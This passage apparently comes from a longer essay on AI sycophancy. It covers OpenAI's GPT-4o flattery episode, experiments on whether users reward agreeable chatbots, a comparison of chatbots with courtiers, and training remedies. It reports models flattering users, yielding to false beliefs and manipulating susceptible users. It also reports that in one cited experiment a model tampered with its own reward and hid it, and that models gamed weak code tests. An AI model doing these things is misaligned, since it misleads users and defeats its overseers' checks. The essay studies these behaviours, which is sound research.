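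OpenAI decided within 24 hours to bring back GPT-4o because paying customers asked for it, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. In an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog, Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o and that the company would watch how much they used it. This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI depends on its users, since it restored a more flattering model for paying customers because they wanted it. But all the posts that Lai collected came from 381 accounts, and many people protested because OpenAI had removed a tool they relied on without asking them, so they might have objected just as strongly to losing a blunt model.

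In October, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That month Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could soon choose a friendlier personality. Fortune (2025) reported that in December he declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that feedback from people who missed GPT-4o had "directly shaped" its next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with changes to personality and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The announcement gives no measurements of sycophancy, so it does not show that OpenAI brought back the flattery.

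The company also overruled users several times. In September 2025, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models partway through an emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen (Wu 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on February 13. TechRadar reported renewed anger and calls to cancel subscriptions, but this time OpenAI did not give in.

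By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1 percent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. Fortune (2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, though the *Times* reporters had written of hundreds of millions. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. Still, the group was small enough for OpenAI to risk losing it. Like Adam Smith's craftsman, OpenAI seems to depend on its customers as a crowd, which would give it a reason to satisfy tastes that millions share and ignore a devoted minority.

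ChatGPT's users did have some power over OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI still had trouble keeping subscribers. But some of the missed sales came from rivals' gains among programmers and businesses. Businesses that pay for working code have less use for compliments, so part of OpenAI's income encourages more truthful answers. OpenAI also earns money from advertising. According to AI News Hub's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026), ads appeared in ChatGPT's free and Go plans a few days before GPT-4o was removed. Advertisers need users to keep coming back, so their money may indirectly encourage flattery.

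### Complaints and lawsuits through 2026

The rollback did not end complaints about flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on Reddit discussions from July to December 2025, in which users still described ChatGPT as a yes-man. Some had tested it by proposing ideas they knew were bad. Others, often people dealing with trauma or isolation, wanted and valued its affirmation. One user remembered the April version as objective and said the flattery began after May. That is nearly the reverse of what happened, so users' memories are a poor record of how the models changed.

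The campaign for GPT-4o also continued. Wu counted 61,846 original posts under the hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. In October 2026, supporters asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the internal numbers that would let other people run it, according to the Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026). Outside developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service, but a thread on OpenAI's community forum gives January 14, 2027 as the shutdown date.

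If people mourn each model they have grown used to, their grief over GPT-4o is weak evidence that flattery had won them over. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that when OpenAI set a date in November 2026 for retiring that model, users complained in much the same way, and fans called its replacement inferior. A critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that the protests over GPT-4o were a sign of the problem, because the model had become so good at catering to people that they fought to keep it, which may be true of some of them.

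The claim that OpenAI flattered users to keep them is now before the courts. On October 14, 2026, eight American states filed separate lawsuits against the company, mainly alleging that it said its products were safe when they were harmful. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate users, increase their use of ChatGPT and make them dependent on it. The published record of the April update supports a weaker charge, that OpenAI rewarded what users liked and released the version they came back to, despite a warning from its own staff. Nothing in that record shows that anyone at the company set out to make the model flatter people. The lawsuits may bring out internal documents that show more about what its managers intended.

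## Experiments on whether users reward flattery

In OpenAI's trials, users preferred the version of GPT-4o that turned out to flatter them, but they may have liked it for other reasons too. The dependence claim assumes that listeners like flattery, so it needs clearer evidence than this. Several research groups have tested the assumption more directly by giving people chatbots that differ mainly in how much they agree with the user.

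### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all by writers the forum had judged to be at fault. One writer had left bags of trash hanging from a tree because the park had no bins. A Reddit user replied that visitors should take their trash home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up commendable.

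On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47 percent of the harmful acts. The paper's summary says that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, but the 49 should be read as percentage points. An earlier version, posted by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) under the same title, has a table of results for the advice requests. Human advisers endorsed the user in 39 percent of their answers, and the models did so in 77 to 94 percent, or about 87 percent on average. The models therefore endorsed users more than twice as often as people did, a gap of about 48 percentage points. If they had done so only 49 percent more often, their rate would have been about 58 percent. The published 49 seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, the results for the three sets of material.

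Most answers took no clear position, and these rates leave them out. When all the answers to the advice requests are counted, GPT-5 explicitly endorsed the user in 39 percent and human advisers did so in 12 percent, but two of the smaller models endorsed users slightly less often than people did. The human answers came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments, which are probably blunter than a friend. The GPT-4o in this test dated from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew, and it already endorsed the user in 91 percent of its clear answers.

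Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a story from the Reddit forum. In one story, a man told his parents that his wife was pregnant while the family was at his brother's house for Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply that either took his side or told him he was in the wrong. In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either supported them or did not.

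The table shows the difference a supportive chatbot made, in points on a 1-to-7 scale, in one of the story experiments and in the live chats.

| Participant's rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.42 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +0.54 | +0.61 |

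Participants also trusted the supportive chatbot more, by 6 to 9 percent. When they wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent of those with a supportive chatbot apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the others. A warmer, chattier style did not change how much the replies affected people's judgment of the conflict. In the second story experiment, with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply. Those participants rated it more highly, but a supportive reply made people surer of themselves regardless of who they thought had written it.

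People gave better ratings to a chatbot that made them less willing to apologize, but the alternative in the live chats was harsh. Cheng and colleagues told both versions to be polite and empathic, and told the unsupportive one to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had deliberately asked for conflicts in which either side might have a point, and the chatbot heard only the user's side. Even a fair-minded user with no vanity might give a low rating to a chatbot that condemned him on that evidence. The experiments had no neutral version, partly because people had often read neutral replies as approval.

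### An ordinary chatbot for comparison

In *Does AI encourage lax thinking*, Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 participants to choose a romantic or relationship problem that was bothering them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its usual settings. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*.

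People who talked with the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed messages. The ordinary chatbot affected liking, enjoyment and engagement much as the validating one did. This makes it less likely that users care only about avoiding condemnation, though a chatbot designed to challenge people is not neutral either. Lee reports the direction of these differences but not their size, and points out that Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, not whether they later made better decisions.

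Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, by varying its instructions. The default version had no special instructions. The frank, "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits, keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, and remain respectful. A mildly sycophantic version looked for reasons to agree and criticized gently, and a strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy.

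Standard tests confirmed that the instructions worked. In one, researchers gave the model each side's account of the same quarrel separately and counted how often it told both people they were not at fault. In another, a simulated user kept arguing against the model's answers to factual questions. The ratings come from separate conversations, in which 200 people each used one of the four versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics.

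| Version | Takes both sides of a quarrel | Right answers after pressure | Respect, compared with objective | Satisfaction, compared with objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19.4% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 24.6% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 40.7% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 62.7% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

On a five-point scale, users rated the default version clearly higher than the objective one. They did not rate either sycophantic version reliably higher than the default, although the strongly sycophantic one gave up nearly all its correct answers under pressure. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small preference. The ratings were also high to begin with (the default averaged 4.41 for satisfaction), which left little room for flattery to raise them.

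None of these participants chose between a true answer and a false one, because the accuracy tests used other questions. In the opinion discussions, people did not change their minds more often with one version than with another, but their confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6 percent with the default. A separate group of 198 people asked for feedback on emails they had drafted. Those with the objective version added about 15 words on average, and those with the mildly sycophantic version added about 7. An AI grader found no reliable difference in the quality of the final emails.

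A university press report, Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), also describes people turning against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. It is harder to tell whether people object to the disagreement or to its tone. Naveed and Fain did not vary the two separately, but comparing their results with those of Cheng and colleagues suggests that tone matters. Cheng and colleagues' chatbot, which condemned people's conduct, lost less than half a point out of seven for quality, while Naveed and Fain's, which politely assessed people's views on plastic, lost more than half a point out of five for satisfaction. If users objected only to disagreement, the condemning chatbot should have fared worse. Cheng and colleagues had told it to sound empathic, which may have made the criticism easier to accept, though the two groups of researchers also asked different questions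 about different subjects.

### When more flattery earns nothing

The largest of these experiments found that users slightly disliked additional flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, most for real money. One decision was how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking with an ordinary chatbot for a few minutes, or after talking with one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

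The ordinary chatbot already favored the user's side, with 62 percent of its arguments supporting the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more sycophantic chatbot. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a choice that took effect for a few of them, but this difference could be due to chance. The differences in ratings and choices are tiny, but with about 10,000 conversations the experiment should have detected any substantial preference for more flattery.

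Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking with the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that it would push people further apart. One participant, for example, was leaning toward signing up for more paid counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that this could raise his earnings but warned him that repetitive work can feel longer than expected, which he may have overlooked. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect on choices compared with no conversation at all.

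To see whether companies were adding flattery, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and about two thirds were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. Among models released since 2024, newer ones were slightly more one-sided, though this could be chance. Even if the trend continued, models would take about ten years to become as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. The messages were about decisions such as saving and investing, so the results are little evidence of how models respond to a user's poems. A version withdrawn within days, like the GPT-4o update, would also hardly affect the trend.

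### How the results fit together

The experiments conflict less than they appear to, because they compare different amounts of agreement. Cheng and colleagues compared support with condemnation. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with a more agreeable one, so they could not test whether users prefer agreement to frankness. Naveed and Fain made both comparisons in one experiment and found a large difference between the objective version and the default, but almost none between the default and a more agreeable version. Approval may therefore rise with agreement up to about the level of current chatbots and then level off. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that models may already be near users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best.

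If so, training on users' ratings would make a frank model more agreeable, but only until more agreeable answers stopped scoring higher. Users' preference for the flattering GPT-4o in OpenAI's trials doesn't quite fit this, unless they liked it for other qualities or the versions it competed with were less agreeable than today's models.

The task probably matters too. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people were discussing their own conduct, with no correct answer to check and nothing to lose during the experiment by being wrong. Someone forecasting a company's earnings for a bonus loses money if the chatbot merely encourages him. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people were more eager to consult the chatbot about problems with a correct answer than about moral ones. Their tasks included moral decisions, but the ratings they report are averages over all 30 tasks, so a preference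 for flattery in a few of them might not show. They acknowledge that flattery may do more harm where a person's identity or ego is involved.

All these ratings also came within minutes of the conversation. A man whose chatbot told him not to apologize might think less of it a month later, if his friend still wasn't speaking to him. People who felt they had learned more from the challenging chatbot might come to value it once they had used what they learned, or they might have stopped talking to it by then. None of these researchers followed their participants long enough to find out. Immediate reactions shape a model trained on thumbs-up ratings, but a company that needs subscribers to renew also has reason to care about later ones.

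### The listener's self-love

In these experiments, the researchers set how much each chatbot would agree, and participants' ratings could not change that. The results therefore concern the listener, whose self-love Plutarch considered the second root of flattery. Lee draws a conclusion close to Plutarch's, that users bear half the responsibility for agreeable AI because the models learned from what users liked.

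Some of the evidence fits well with Plutarch's account of the flatterer as a witness to the listener's merits, who has to seem impartial. Cheng and colleagues found that 7 percent of participants with the supportive chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8 percent with the unsupportive one. In the experiment that varied the supposed author, replies that took the user's side had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. These people seem to have felt fairly judged.

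If people reward agreement because they love themselves, they should reward it more when their own conduct is in question. But participants who imagined being someone else rated the supportive chatbot 0.42 points higher for quality, nearly the same margin as the 0.46 points among those who discussed their own quarrels. Perhaps imagining oneself in a story is enough to arouse some pride. The two experiments also differed in format, since one used a single written reply and the other a conversation. Still, the similarity suggests that much of the preference may have more ordinary causes, such as finding a kind reply pleasant to read or thinking that the supportive reply was correct.

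Cheng and colleagues found no personal trait that reliably changed how much people preferred the supportive chatbot. They measured age, gender, attitudes to AI and answers to a short personality questionnaire, but not vanity. Plutarch might have replied that everyone loves himself, which would explain the result but make his theory hard to test. A better test would ask participants who was right in a quarrel of their own and in a stranger's, then have them rate replies about each. If they rewarded agreement with their verdict equally in both cases, self-love would add little to the preference for agreement. If they rewarded it more in their own case, and vain people did so most, Plutarch's explanation would have much stronger support.

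These experiments also provide little evidence about praise, since they mainly varied whether a chatbot took the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann's instruction increased both agreement and compliments, and people may have liked one and disliked the other. Their result is still some evidence against Samuel Johnson's view that a patron used to praise keeps wanting more, because participants who had just talked with an agreeable chatbot showed no desire for a more agreeable one. But the experiment took about an hour, and Johnson was writing about rich men who had heard praise at dinner for years.

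## Whether a trained model depends on favor in the way a courtier does

When a courtier praises his king's poem, he hopes for something in return. A user who enjoys a chatbot's praise usually does nothing for the chatbot. If the user presses the thumbs-up button, the company may use the rating to train a later version, but the version that gave the praise receives nothing and doesn't change. The old explanation of flattery can cover this case only if it doesn't require the flatterer to stand to gain from the listener.

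### What each receives, and from whom

Lucian's scholar hopes for a reward from the man he praises, at whose table he eats. A chatbot's manner was shaped by ratings given well before the user typed his question, mostly by other people, often paid contractors. Even during training, the model receives only a score, and nobody has shown that the score matters to it as dinner matters to the scholar.

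Human flatterers don't always have a future reward in mind. Eylon and Heyd (2008) point out in *Flattery* that even cynical flatterers become obsequious once flattery is a habit. An old courtier who keeps praising a king after his abdication is fairly similar to a model whose training is over, since past rewards explain what he says and he expects no more. But the courtier once wanted something from the king, and it is doubtful whether a model ever wanted anything from the people whose approval it was trained on.

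Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, compare human and AI sycophancy in more detail. A human flatterer usually has a recognized rank below his listener and adjusts to him over many meetings. He steers the conversation toward things he can praise, often in front of other people. A chatbot has no fixed rank, because the same user may treat it as an assistant, an expert and a confidant. It mostly waits for the user to reveal an opinion, and it applies the same learned tendencies to everybody, in private. Some of these contrasts have weakened. ChatGPT can draw on a user's earlier conversations, and the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to treat easily influenced users differently from others.

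The scholar could have left at the start and lived on lupines, though by the end nobody else would hire him. A model cannot resign, and its developer can retrain or withdraw it at any time. On Pettit's account of freedom, that power would make the developer, rather than any individual user, the model's master. But Pettit's slave watches his master's mood because he knows what the master could do to him. A model would need some equivalent of that knowledge for its position to affect what it says.

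### What a model wants and knows

Rehani and colleagues quote the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2021 described sycophants as people who "just want to do whatever it takes to make ...". A model like that would want the listener's pleasure for its own sake, while a courtier wants it for what it will bring him.

It is hard to tell from a model's behavior whether it wants anything. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that very different motives can produce behavior that reinforcement learning rewards. A model might pursue the reward itself, or pursue some long-term goal and collect reward along the way. Or it might have a collection of habits, each tied to certain situations, and no general aim. All three models would praise a plan to open an umbrella shop in the desert if training had rewarded that kind of praise.

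A model that seeks reward and one that agrees with users out of habit might behave differently when a new way to get the reward appears. *Governing AI through character* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that began with political sycophancy and went on to more serious ways of exploiting badly specified goals. The model then tampered with its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also tried to hide what it had done. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tried to tamper in 100,000 trials. A habit of agreeing with users would not lead a model to do this, so the result hints that the model had learned something more general. However, its training had also included other kinds of cheating, and the tampering was rare.

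A model, like a courtier, can have the correct answer available and still give a different one. Vennemeyer and colleagues counted agreement as sycophantic only when the model gave the right answer to the same question asked neutrally, which excludes simple ignorance. *When the market asks no price* reports that Shiromani and colleagues found signs of the correct answer in models' internal activity even as the models agreed with a mistaken user. It also reports that models trained to reason at length sometimes produced justifications for a user's wrong suggestion.

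A speaker who doesn't understand his own flattery may still be flattering. Eylon and Heyd describe a manipulative flatterer, who understands his scheme completely, and an obsequious one, who partly deceives himself about his motives. Johnson's hangers-on, who persuaded themselves to admire a great man, belong with the second sort. The philosophers Eisikovits and Turner, in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*, write that AIs cannot be aware of their own sycophancy because, so far, they are not aware of anything. That is a large claim, and the comparison with human flatterers doesn't require it.

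### The objection from motive

Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, argue that no language model can be a sycophant. Like Batzner and colleagues, they trace the word's history and find that it implies a person acting for a purpose. They say language models have no interests, social aims or idea of advantage. At most a model can be complacent, meaning it tends not to question what the user tells it. They worry that people who think of models as sycophants will try to teach the models not to flatter but won't change the rewards that made flattery normal.

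Du and colleagues likewise hold that human sycophancy is deliberate and that AI sycophancy comes from training data, training goals and design choices. They keep the word but redefine it as excessive or uncritical validation of what a user says about facts, judgments or feelings.

A word's history is a weak guide to how people may use it now. People have said for decades that computers have memory, though computers don't remember things as people do. Most tests of sycophancy also don't measure motive. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* acknowledges that the human term implies intention, but its experiments only compare a model's answers to each question with and without the user's wrong belief, so that mistakes the model would have made anyway cancel out.

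Germani and Spitale still have a point about how the word affects readers. *Governing AI through character* observes that to call a model sycophantic is to condemn it as insincere, while the tests measure only whether it agreed. Someone who reads that a chatbot is sycophantic in 40 percent of its answers may conclude that it is lying to them.

"Complacent" also has problems. It fits a chatbot that lets a false claim pass, but hardly one that calls a gag gift genius, because that praise goes beyond anything the user said. It is an even worse fit for a model that picks out easily influenced users and gives them special treatment. In people, complacency is also a state of mind. Germani and Spitale mostly assert that models have no aims. They may well be right about today's chatbots, but the claim is hard to establish when several motives would produce the same answers.

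### Whether the claim needs a motive

Even if models have no aims, approval training could make them flatter, because it makes well-liked answers more common whatever produced them. The dependence claim predicts that a speaker flatters more when the listener controls the reward. This could be true of a speaker with no wants if something else made the reward shape its behavior. The training algorithm does this in a model, as hope does in a courtier.

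The words "to please the listener" in the definition of flattery can describe an intention, as when a man dresses up to impress his employer. They can also describe why something exists, as when people say that flowers are bright to attract bees. The second reading fits a model's praise, which exists because it pleased raters.

The looser reading has ancient support. *Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory* finds two features in the Greek idea of the flatterer, a low position and a scheming purpose, and notes that they need not occur together. In Plato's *Gorgias*, flattery is a practice that guesses at what is pleasant and ignores what is best. Pastry cooking flatters the body while pretending to do the work of medicine. The baker may have no scheming purpose, and Eylon and Heyd remark that Plato's bakers seem not to realize there is anything shameful in their trade.

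Eylon and Heyd define flattery by its motive, so even a true compliment is flattery if the speaker gives it to win favor. By this definition, a model without motives could not flatter. But their objection to such compliments applies to models too. They argue that a flatterer's praise does not pass on knowledge, even when it is true, because he would have said something false just as readily if that had been useful. They add that a flatterer who doesn't know his own reasons is unreliable in the same way.

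A listener learns little from praise that bad work receives almost as often as good work. Suppose half of all business plans are good, and a chatbot praises 90 percent of the good ones and 80 percent of the bad ones. Its praise should raise a user's estimate that his plan is good from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. If it praised only 20 percent of the bad plans, the estimate would rise to about 82 percent. The user needs to know how often the chatbot praises bad plans, and its motives matter to him only as a clue to that.

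Motive matters more once the rewards stop, because a courtier may then stop flattering, while a model that flatters out of habit would continue. Researchers could test for this difference by randomly telling a model either that the user's rating will affect its training or that nobody will rate the conversation. If the model agreed with users more when told that ratings would affect its training, it would be responding to the prospect of reward, as a courtier does. Even then, it might only be imitating the many people in its training text who flatter those with power over them.

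If the speaker has no motive, more of the explanation for flattery lies with the listener. Unlike Plutarch, Eylon and Heyd think that nobody can flatter himself, because flattery takes two people. But a user who proudly describes his plan and gets his own opinion back in better prose comes close to flattering himself. Germani and Spitale regard such an answer as largely a reworking of what the user already assumed.

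### A flatterer or an obsequious man

Aristotle's flatterer wants some benefit, while his obsequious man praises everything with no further aim. According to *Philosophical analysis of sycophancy as artificial vice rooted in RLHF* (2026), a summary of a paper by Turner and Eisikovits, the AI is the obsequious one and the companies that profit from it are the flatterers. The abstract of a talk by Turner, in Bentley University's *Philosophy Research Colloquium*, says instead that AI sycophancy can take both forms. Turner and Eisikovits call AI sycophancy an Aristotelian vice, but their article also says that calling AIs sycophantic describes patterns of behavior and not character. They can only be using "vice" loosely, because for Aristotle a vice is a settled state of character.

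A chatbot with no aims fits the bare definition of the obsequious man, but Aristotle's obsequious man also thinks that he must not cause anyone pain, which is a kind of motive. Eylon and Heyd's version of him is needier. He longs for attention from someone above him and hopes that enough praise will make them friends, which it cannot do while the difference in rank remains. Nothing indicates that a chatbot has this longing, though some of its users do. Eisikovits and Turner argue that such users will be disappointed, because Aristotle's best kind of friendship requires trust and equality. A sycophant cannot be trusted to tell the truth, and he gives up his equal standing by saying only what the other person wants to hear.

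A model's conduct may be a better guide to this question than its inner states. An obsequious man is agreeable to everybody, while a flatterer is agreeable to those who can benefit him. Most chatbots seem closer to the obsequious man because they are equally warm to every user. The model trained on simulated ratings was closer to the flatterer because it manipulated only the few users who rewarded it. Its developers had rewarded it differently from most chatbots, so the answer may depend on how a particular model was trained.

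### Whose gain it is

If a chatbot's flattery benefits anyone besides the user, it is probably the company. Eisikovits and Turner point out that people keep using a chatbot they like and may tell it more about themselves, which gives the company more data. The company is like a restaurant owner who hires cheerful waiters because he needs customers to come back. A waiter on a fixed wage may be cheerful by nature, but the owner's dependence still explains why customers meet so many cheerful waiters.

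Companies' pursuit of profit is not the only cause of sycophancy in chatbots. OLMo 3, made by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that gives its models away, nearly always shared the user's opinion in the tests by Yang and colleagues. It may have picked up this tendency from companies' models that wrote some of its training text, but the institute had no subscribers to keep. *AI Chatbots and Trust*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, therefore goes too far when it argues that sycophancy comes from companies' for-profit decisions and not from anything about the technology. Germani and Spitale allow that well-meaning developers can produce an agreeable model by accident and that others can exploit the agreeableness to keep users comfortable.

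A company that pleases millions through one model also differs from a courtier in scale. Eylon and Heyd discuss Bernard de Mandeville, an eighteenth-century writer who thought that lawgivers had flattered the whole human race to make people put the public good before their own. He held that people suspect the motive behind praise less when it is addressed to a wider audience. Eylon and Heyd think he stretched the word "flattery" until it lost its core meaning. A chatbot is a stranger case because a single design produces the praise, but each user receives it as a remark about himself.

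### If each user trained his own model

A model would be much more like a courtier if its developer kept a separate copy for each user and continually updated that copy on the user's ratings. The user would then reward the copy soon after it answered, and the reward would change what it told that user next.

Suppose a model starts out agreeing with a user's false belief 30 percent of the time. One user prefers the agreeing answer in 80 percent of comparisons, and another prefers it in 30 percent. If they rate equally often and share one model that can't tell them apart, the agreeing answer wins 55 percent of comparisons. Under the formula for RLHF given earlier, with an optimization strength of 2, the shared model would then agree with each of them about 39 percent of the time. If each user instead had a separate copy trained only on his own ratings, the first would get a flatterer that agreed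 about 87 percent of the time, and the second would get a frank adviser, like Taizong's Wei Zheng, that agreed about 7 percent of the time.

Each user would also have far more influence on his own copy than on a shared model, because he would be the copy's only patron. One rating among a million hardly affects a shared model, just as one customer among a thousand hardly affects Smith's craftsman.

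The copy still would not have to hope for anything. If the developer rewarded each answer separately, training would favor whatever pleased the user right then. If the developer rewarded total approval over months, training could also favor answers that made later approval easier to win, for example by making the user fonder of praise or less inclined to ask anyone else. Lucian's scholar also works for later favor when he courts the steward. And if the company deleted the copies whose users had canceled their subscriptions, a copy could lose its place as the scholar did, and only the copies that had kept their subscribers would remain.

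## Remedies that change who or what the speaker depends on

A model trained only on one user's ratings would depend on him about as much as a program can depend on anyone. Most proposed remedies for sycophancy reduce the model's dependence on the user. Developers can have someone else judge the answers, reward something other than immediate approval, hide the user's opinion from the model, or write down the character they want it to have. Users can also ask for frankness. But training always needs some basis for making certain answers more common, so a model that no longer depends on its listener will still depend on something else.

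### Other judges

If raters favor agreement because they share the user's mistake, developers could choose raters who don't share it. A doctor would mark down an answer saying that muscle can turn into fat, even if most users would like it. But a doctor may still prefer the kinder of two answers, and a model trained on doctors' ratings would learn to agree with doctors, even where the profession is wrong. The case for independent raters also rests on an untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues.

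A language model can also do the judging, guided by written principles. Anthropic's researchers introduced one such method, constitutional AI, in 2022. A model answered a harmful request, criticized its answer using a principle, and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. Then a model compared pairs of new answers and picked the one that fitted a principle better, and its choices helped train the reward model. However, people still judged which answers were helpful, and they are more likely to mistake flattery for helpfulness than for harmlessness.

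Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that written prohibitions protect against sycophancy better than ratings do. Someone choosing the better of two answers weighs accuracy, tone, detail and much else at once. The model can't recover all of that from a single choice, so it learns something simpler that tends to go with the choice, such as agreement. Someone explaining what is wrong with an answer can list separate errors that others can check individually.

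The argument is reasonable for factual errors, but *Via Negativa* contains no experiments, and some of its evidence is doubtful. Quan Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on people's preferences, but in their tests Claude 1.3 nearly always gave in when the user doubted its answer. Prohibitions also work less well for praise than for factual errors, because nobody can specify the point at which praise of a poem becomes too warm. Quan Cheng accepts that tone and helpfulness may be hard to define by listing what to avoid.

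An AI judge also has preferences, some learned from people's ratings. Training on preference data made OLMo 3 give in to users more often, even though fixed rules and AI judges, rather than people, chose most of the preferred responses in that data. Replacing human raters therefore removes their direct influence, but the model may still learn many of their preferences from the AI judge.

### Answers that a program can check

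A program that compares an answer with an answer key has no opinion to flatter. Suppose a user insists on a false sum, and the program gives 1 point to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one. Under the formula for RLHF given earlier, with an optimization strength of 2, training would reduce how often the model agrees with the user from 30 percent of the time to about 5 percent. If such a program did reward agreement with a false claim, Shapira and colleagues would attribute this to a design mistake, since the program doesn't rely on raters' preferences.

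Training may work even without rewards for right answers. Quan Cheng describes research in which developers penalized a model's wrong solutions to math problems but did not reward its correct ones. The model did as well as models trained with standard methods, apparently because it already produced good solutions and only needed to produce fewer bad ones.

Honesty about arithmetic may not carry over to other subjects. OLMo 3 came to agree with users' opinions more often during a stage of training that mostly rewarded checkable answers. Few users ask for something that a program can check. Developers can write more checks, but then the model depends on whoever writes them. In the experiment with hurried judges, models learned to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests the judges were likely to try.

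A speaker can also flatter without saying anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports a simulation in which users talked with a chatbot and updated their beliefs perfectly rationally. It ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every rate of sycophancy. The more often the chatbot was sycophantic, the more users became firmly convinced of something false. According to The Decoder, limiting the chatbot to true information reduced these cases but didn't eliminate them, because it could still choose the truths that supported the user's view. Johnson's dependent began similarly, by praising advantages his patron really had.

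Unlike real people, these simulated users had no friends to ask and no other source of information, which probably made the chatbot more influential than a real one would be. Still, the simulation shows that checking each statement can miss flattery that comes from choosing which statements to present.

### A penalty on agreement

Developers can keep training on people's ratings but subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large this penalty must be to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. Of all the ways to do that, theirs changes the trained model's behavior the least, so that the model keeps the other things it learned from raters.

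As before, agreement rises when the average of e^(*βr*) over agreeing answers, *M*(agree), is larger than the average over correcting ones, *M*(correct). Subtracting a penalty *λ* from the score of every agreeing answer multiplies *M*(agree) by e^(−*βλ*). Agreement stays where it started if the two averages are then equal:

*M*(agree) × e^(−*βλ*) = *M*(correct)

Solving for the penalty gives

*λ* = (1/*β*) × ln[*M*(agree) / *M*(correct)]

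If this is negative, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

The formula simplifies when every agreeing answer has the same score *a* and every correcting answer has the same score *c*. Then *M*(agree) is e^(*βa*) and *M*(correct) is e^(*βc*). The logarithm of their ratio is *β*(*a* − *c*), so *λ* = *a* − *c*. If agreeing answers score 0.5 higher, the penalty is 0.5, however strong the optimization is. In the earlier example with this gap, the penalty would keep agreement at 30 percent instead of letting it rise to about 54 percent.

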